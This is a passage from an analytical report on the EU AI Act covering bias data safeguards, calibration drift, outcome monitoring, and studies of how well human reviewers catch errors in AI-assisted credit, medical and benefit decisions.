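The final text allows an organisation to use sensitive data only when strictly necessary to correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The organisation must restrict re-use and access, and record why it needed the sensitive data. It may not share the data with any other party, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

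Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment creates no obligation to detect bias, but providers of high-risk systems already have one under Article 10. The sentence in Article 4a that disclaims this obligation applies only to the newly added organisations.

Two of the safeguards make thresholds harder to manage. A bank can't use this permission to send its applicants' ethnic origins to the provider, so banks can't pool their records to get a larger sample. Each bank could instead count its errors by group and share only the totals, provided no total is small enough to identify someone. Because of the deletion rule, an organisation that has corrected a bias can't use the same data to check later whether the bias has returned. It would have to show strict necessity again and collect new data.

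It is also unclear whether Article 4a would cover a live system that reads each applicant's ethnic origin to choose a threshold. Testing for bias and then changing the model fits the words "detection and correction" much better. This uncertainty is another reason to prefer one strict referral threshold for everyone.

### How a good threshold goes out of date

A threshold that works for every group at launch may not work a year later, possibly because the mix of applicants has changed. The system from the earlier sections refers every output scored below 0.90 to a reviewer, which is half of all cases. If more people with complicated files apply, that share might rise to 70%. The scores can remain as reliable as before, but at 1,000 applications a day the bank would need 30 reviewers instead of 21.

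A change in the link between inputs and outcomes does more damage. In a recession, people with the same income and savings as last year's applicants are more likely to default. Suppose the overall default rate rises from 10% to 15%, while defaulters and reliable applicants each have the same mix of incomes and savings as before. An applicant with a score of 0.30 now has about a 40% risk of default. With the same threshold, the bank now accepts much riskier loans than it intended.

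Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) documented this kind of decay in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*. They built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. All seven came to overestimate patients' risk. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. The models' ability to rank patients held up throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC, which measures ranking, would have missed the overestimate.

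The effect of a fixed alert threshold can also change within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a sepsis warning model in 24 US hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Many of the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified, but the count alone isn't enough to determine how many.

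A system's own success can change the data used to recalibrate it. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating, and doctors treat them all, which halves the risk. Only 20 deteriorate, so the model seems to overestimate. If the provider lowers the score to 20% and the alert threshold is 30%, similar patients will no longer trigger an alert, and without treatment, 40 in every 100 will deteriorate. Before recalibrating, the provider needs to know which patients received treatment because of an alert.

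Article 15(4) of the Act requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into a system's future inputs. Meding points out that this applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. A credit model that the provider retrains in-house every quarter may fall outside that wording, although the feedback is the same. Article 10 covers part of the problem because it requires providers to check for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

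### Monitoring when outcomes arrive late

A bank may need two years to learn whether a borrower defaults, but it can watch the referral rate from the first day. If a system normally refers 35% of cases, chance alone will usually keep the rate between 32% and 38% in a month with 1,000 cases. A rate of 40% is a clear sign that something has changed. Changes in the applicants' incomes, the number of missing fields and the spread of the scores can also be early warnings.

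None of these would detect a recession that left the applications looking the same. To detect one, the bank has to compare early outcomes for loans of the same age. Suppose 3% of borrowers normally default within six months, and the bank makes 2,000 loans in a quarter. It expects about 60 early defaults. If it sees 90, which is almost four standard deviations above that, it learns of the problem 18 months sooner than if it had waited for final results. The comparison can mislead if borrowers have started to default earlier but not more often, so the bank should treat a high count as a reason to investigate.

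When a person can determine the right answer, as in many benefit claims, a random sample of unreferred cases provides evidence faster, but little of it is about small groups. If a group accounts for 5% of claims, a monthly sample of 300 contains about 15 from that group, so collecting 299 takes about 20 months. The deployer can sample that group more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when it calculates the overall error rate.

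Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale and to include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. A provider who waits for the template will have little time to arrange to get outcome data from deployers, who hold most of it. The contract should specify which counts the deployer sends back, how often, and for which groups.

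### What the provider has to disclose

Meding concludes that Article 13(1) probably doesn't require any particular fairness measure. But the group figures that Article 13(3) requires "when appropriate" should cover more than error rates and sample sizes. For a credit or hiring system, they should also include the share of flags that were correct, the referral rate and the base rate for each group. The provider must already list the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts in the technical documentation, so if it has these figures ready for an authority, it has little reason to withhold them from the deployer.

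The entry on circumstances that affect accuracy also needs numbers, because "performance may vary over time" is true of any system and therefore uninformative. For the credit model, the entry could state that the provider tested it at a default rate of 10%, that at a default rate of 15% a score of 0.30 corresponds to a risk of about 40%, and that the deployer should stop automatic approvals if early defaults exceed a specified number.

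The pre-determined changes listed in the instructions can include threshold updates. For example, the provider could recalculate the referral threshold every quarter from the latest 5,000 checked cases, choosing a value between 0.93 and 0.98 that keeps the error rate among unreferred cases below 2% in each listed group. If no value in that range met the 2% limit, a person would decide every case until the provider had retested the system. The plan should also cover recalibrating the scores, because this can change who gets a review even if the threshold stays at 0.95. An update outside the plan could count as a substantial modification.

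## Whether human reviewers catch the errors sent to them

A referral threshold protects people only if the reviewer corrects the errors that the system refers. The reviewer's error rate in the cost rule, h, depends on the share of referred outputs that are wrong (e), the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects (d), and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns (q):

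h = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)q

Suppose half of all referred outputs are wrong (e = 50%), and a loan officer corrects 40% of these errors (d) but also overturns 5% of the correct outputs (q). The error rate after review (h) is then 32.5%, which is poor but better than the 50% without review. If only 5% of referred outputs were wrong, the same officer would raise the error rate to almost 8%. Review reduces errors only when e is greater than q/(d + q), which is about 11% here.

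To correct an error, a reviewer has to notice it, know the right answer, have enough time, have the authority to change the output, and then change it. If each step succeeds nine times out of ten, the reviewer corrects 59% of errors.

### Noticing the error

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews one of the clearest experiments on automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

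| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures don't apply directly to clinical practice, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong.

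Training doesn't reliably enable reviewers to catch AI errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, far more preparation than most loan officers will get. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did. The physicians who were offered suggestions with planted, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

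Reviewers of AI-written code miss errors too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. A deployer therefore can't count on finding missed errors by asking reviewers which decisions they are unsure about.

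Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A deployer choosing reviewers for benefit claims should probably prioritize knowledge of benefits law over knowledge of the software.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks immediately after one where the checks had failed. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11.

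Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot assessed real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors evidently weren't just copying the chatbot, but the comparison doesn't show how many of its errors they would have caught.

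### Knowing the right answer

A reviewer who doubts an output may not have a better answer. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), Zhang and colleagues showed people the system's confidence in each recommendation. People appropriately accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, and they struggled with the same cases as the system.

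Referral thresholds send reviewers exactly those cases, so a provider should specify what extra information the reviewer needs to see or request, and measure accuracy with that information available.

People also reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. The AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If it was equally accurate in the experiment, participants must have rejected at least a third of its correct answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that people rely too little on AI more often than they rely on it too much. This second failure raises q, and a provider who tests only for automation bias will miss it.

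The same thing may have happened to the doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

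Some later trials found larger benefits. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that training in AI, or a workflow in which doctor and model collaborate, may explain this. But greater willingness to use a model's advice can also do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision about ten times more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what the professionals achieved without AI. A trial in which the AI's advice is mostly correct is therefore little evidence of how well people catch errors.

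### Having the time

In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The difference doesn't prove that spending longer helped them find the defect, because repairing code also takes time.

Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading. A deployer that measures reviewers by how much they click or type may therefore reward those who miss defects.

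Reviewers are also more likely to defer to an output that is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In a benefits office, showing the payslip next to the system's calculation might reduce this deference more than a longer warning about automation bias would.

### Authority without protection

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested what happens when professionals are completely free to disagree with an AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

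The "applicants" were 528 other people who had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to return. The researchers used these results to build two kinds of AI. The generic kind used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The fair kind left out gender and nationality.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with one kind of AI. The AI graded both applicants and showed how each characteristic had affected the grade. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. Those with the generic AI had been told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

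Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when its overall grades for two applicants differed clearly, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their overrides partly favoured the kind of applicant they already preferred, so many did nothing to remove the AI's bias.

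The experiment is unusually relevant to Article 14 because the participants were professionals who had a warning, an explanation and full authority. However, adding up numbers is a crude substitute for a job, and nobody's career was at stake. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

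An American experiment had a similar result with race. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the bias of a simulated AI that gave them suggestions. The AI was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

### What displayed information does

A screen can help a reviewer by pointing out doubtful cases or making an output easier to check, but it can also just make the reviewer more confident.

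Displayed confidence has the clearest effect on how people feel about their decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. Neither of the two kinds of explanation tested changed their confidence or how much they said they relied on the system. Vague wording is a poor substitute for a number. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work in which hedged answers made people accept less of the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

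A confidence signal improved physicians' decisions in the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not see these signals (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

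The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so it gave the physicians information that ChatGPT's own answer didn't contain. The physicians also presumably knew enough medicine to act on a warning, an advantage Zhang's participants lacked. The trial doesn't show whether the traffic light or the benchmark figure made the difference. A signal might also help less when far fewer than half of the recommendations are wrong.

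The evidence that explanations help is weaker. In the experiment with difficult questions, adding an explanation to the AI's answer left accuracy at 48.8%, although participants felt more confident. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested whether explanations about fairness made people rely less on AI advice in parole decisions. Agreement with the AI fell from 58.9% to 56.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

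In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found an exception. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 advice.

| Advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
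| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (may be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first, 80% for the list | 2.5 points (may be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning may have helped because it gives a radiologist something to compare with the image. However, the model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers corrected for this statistically, but it disappeared when they compared only cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. That comparison excluded many cases where the format could have mattered, so it is still unclear whether the format itself helped.

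The list of five did worst, even though doctors commonly work with such lists. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists still followed it in most cases. The list always had five entries, so its length didn't show how uncertain the model was. A list that gets longer when the model is less certain might work better, but this experiment didn't test one.

Long records of an AI agent's work are harder to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of people reviewing the work of an agent that browses the web. People who wrongly accepted an answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy. When they missed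 an error, they were more confident than people using the old display.

To find out whether a display improves oversight, a provider has to test it with some wrong outputs and count how many of them reviewers correct. Reviewers may like a display or work faster with it without catching more errors. The test should also count the correct outputs that reviewers overturn, since a display full of warnings could reduce automation bias by making people distrust everything.

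### When errors are rare

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that professional inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Alert fatigue has a similar effect, because people start to dismiss real alarms after enough false ones. Raising a referral threshold can cause both problems, because it adds cases in which the system is more likely to be right.

The table below uses the earlier system with three levels of confidence, which makes 225 errors in 1,000 cases. The correction rates are invented to illustrate what happens if reviewers become less attentive as errors get rarer.

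| Outputs referred | Number reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.70 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 80 (at a rate of 80%) |
| Scores below 0.90 | 500 | 190 (38%) | 114 (at a rate of 60%) |
| All | 1,000 | 225 (22.5%) | 101 (at a rate of 45%) |

At these rates, reviewing every case takes twice as much work as reviewing half of them and corrects fewer errors. Any deployer that has people review every refusal runs this risk. The deployer should measure the correction rate again whenever it extends review to more cases.

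*Flow-by-Flow* cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that keeping supervisors vigilant requires more pay as the AI becomes more accurate. Planting errors in the cases they review should help, because reviewers then find something regularly and know that someone will notice if they stop looking. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real bags.

### What an override rate can prove

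Many deployers will record how often reviewers overrule the system, because the software can count this automatically. The rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose two benefits offices each review 1,000 outputs and overrule 20 of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 18 | 16 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 2 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
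| Wrong after review | 4 | 388 |

Office A has a good system and good reviewers, while Office B has a bad system and reviewers who rarely notice its errors. The case of the loan officer who overruled none of 150 flags was clearer only because 80 of the flags were known to be wrong.

A high rate doesn't prove much either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overruled the AI constantly without removing its bias.

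An office can distinguish between the two explanations by having another person decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. If that person made no mistakes, they would disagree with about two of 100 outputs at Office A and 40 at Office B. An office can also measure the correction rate directly by planting errors. Of 20 planted errors, reviewers would catch about 18 at Office A and about one at Office B.

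One month of planted cases gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If they catch 96 of 120 over six months, the range narrows to about 72% to 87%. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the office will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch.

Reviewers' correction rate deserves as much testing as the model. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to find mistakes in American food assistance payments, and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. If they corrected only 60%, combining AI with ordinary review would bring 24 jurisdictions to their target. If the AI detected 60% of detectable errors instead of 80%, the number would be 25, so the two shortfalls have about the same effect.

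That 80% may be too high for difficult material. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. Checking a scientific paper is harder than checking a payslip, but the experiment shows how poorly experts can do at finding planted errors.

### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

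Green (2021) draws a more radical conclusion from this kind of evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven, including the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, require "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that people can't provide the protection that human oversight policies promise. Police in London judged face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges override risk scores, but frequently to detain people the system recommended for release. They are also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

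Green argues that the policies themselves do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green writes that if officials trust an algorithm only because people will often override it, they should improve it or stop using it.

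Green would instead require a public agency to justify using an algorithm and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Human oversight does sometimes succeed. Green mentions an American child welfare office whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and The Parliament Magazine also cites child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice. The trials with traffic lights and step-by-step reasoning, both published after Green's paper, suggest that better displays can help. In these cases the people had relevant expertise and could compare the output with other information.

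The article in The Parliament Magazine nevertheless agrees with Green that oversight often fails. It found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. It concludes that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human overseers only in cases where there is proof that they prevent harm.

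Another response is to check the reviewers as well as the AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recommend giving reviewers guidelines on when to override the AI, a way to justify overrides, and data on their own performance and biases. They also recommend monitoring the decisions people and AI make together, because testing the AI alone would miss any bias reviewers add. In the programming study, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

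Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too general, but the warning about false security applies to the AI Act. The Act requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but it doesn't explicitly require them to show, before a system goes on sale, that reviewers catch errors. The draft oversight standard has a clause on testing for automation bias and, according to DIN's contents list, others on overload and on reviewing who is assigned to oversight. Until such tests are compulsory, a provider who can't report a correction rate shouldn't count human review as reducing risk.

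### Using penalties to pay for good oversight

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, approaches the problem through contracts. Suppose a company sells AI-assisted scan readings to hospitals and promises that a doctor will catch the AI's errors. A hospital can't tell from the readings whether the doctor is still attentive. The company could make its promise credible by agreeing to pay a penalty when a reading fails.

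If a failure costs the hospital v, and the hospital can prove it with probability θ, the penalty L has to be at least

L = v/θ

to make the hospital whole on average. If it can prove half of all failures, the penalty must be twice the loss. A court that enforces only the actual loss makes this impossible, because some failures always go unproved.

English courts may enforce a larger penalty if it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes they would recognise preserved human oversight as such an interest, but only where penalties are large enough to make promises of oversight credible. That depends in turn on what companies expect the courts to enforce. If m is the expected limit, as a multiple of the loss, the next expected limit is

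1 + λF(m)

F(m) is the share of cases in which a penalty of m times the loss would be large enough, and λ is the extra multiple that courts allow. With Bauer's figures for England, expectations above 1.77 rise towards 4, and those below it fall to 1. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, expectations can fall below 1.77 and stay low even after cover returns.

Bauer proved the core of the argument in the proof-checking language Lean, but the proof can't establish the legal assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised oversight capability as a legitimate interest, and a single judgment against it would refute the model for that court's country. The 1.77 is not estimated from data, and other plausible inputs put it between about 1.6 and 2.2. Bauer, who discloses running a compliance company, adds that companies could avoid the problem by drafting the payment as a price adjustment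 instead of a penalty.

Planted errors and independent second reviews measure the capacity for oversight fairly directly, so Bauer's premise in the model, that a regulator can verify this capacity no better than a client can, is also too pessimistic. Higher stakes do not guarantee better reviewers either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment departed from the AI's advice even though doing so lost them money. The penalty also goes to the client, so if a credit-scoring company paid one to a bank, the applicant whom the bank wrongly refused might get nothing.

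In Bauer's account, failures become harder to prove when the reviewer relies on the same AI model as the system under review. If the hospital could otherwise prove 85% of failures, and sharing a model hides 40% of those, the necessary penalty rises from 1.2 to almost 2 times the loss. Bauer cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong on one set of tasks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A deployer should therefore know which AI tools its reviewers use, and test whether reviewers still catch planted errors when using them.
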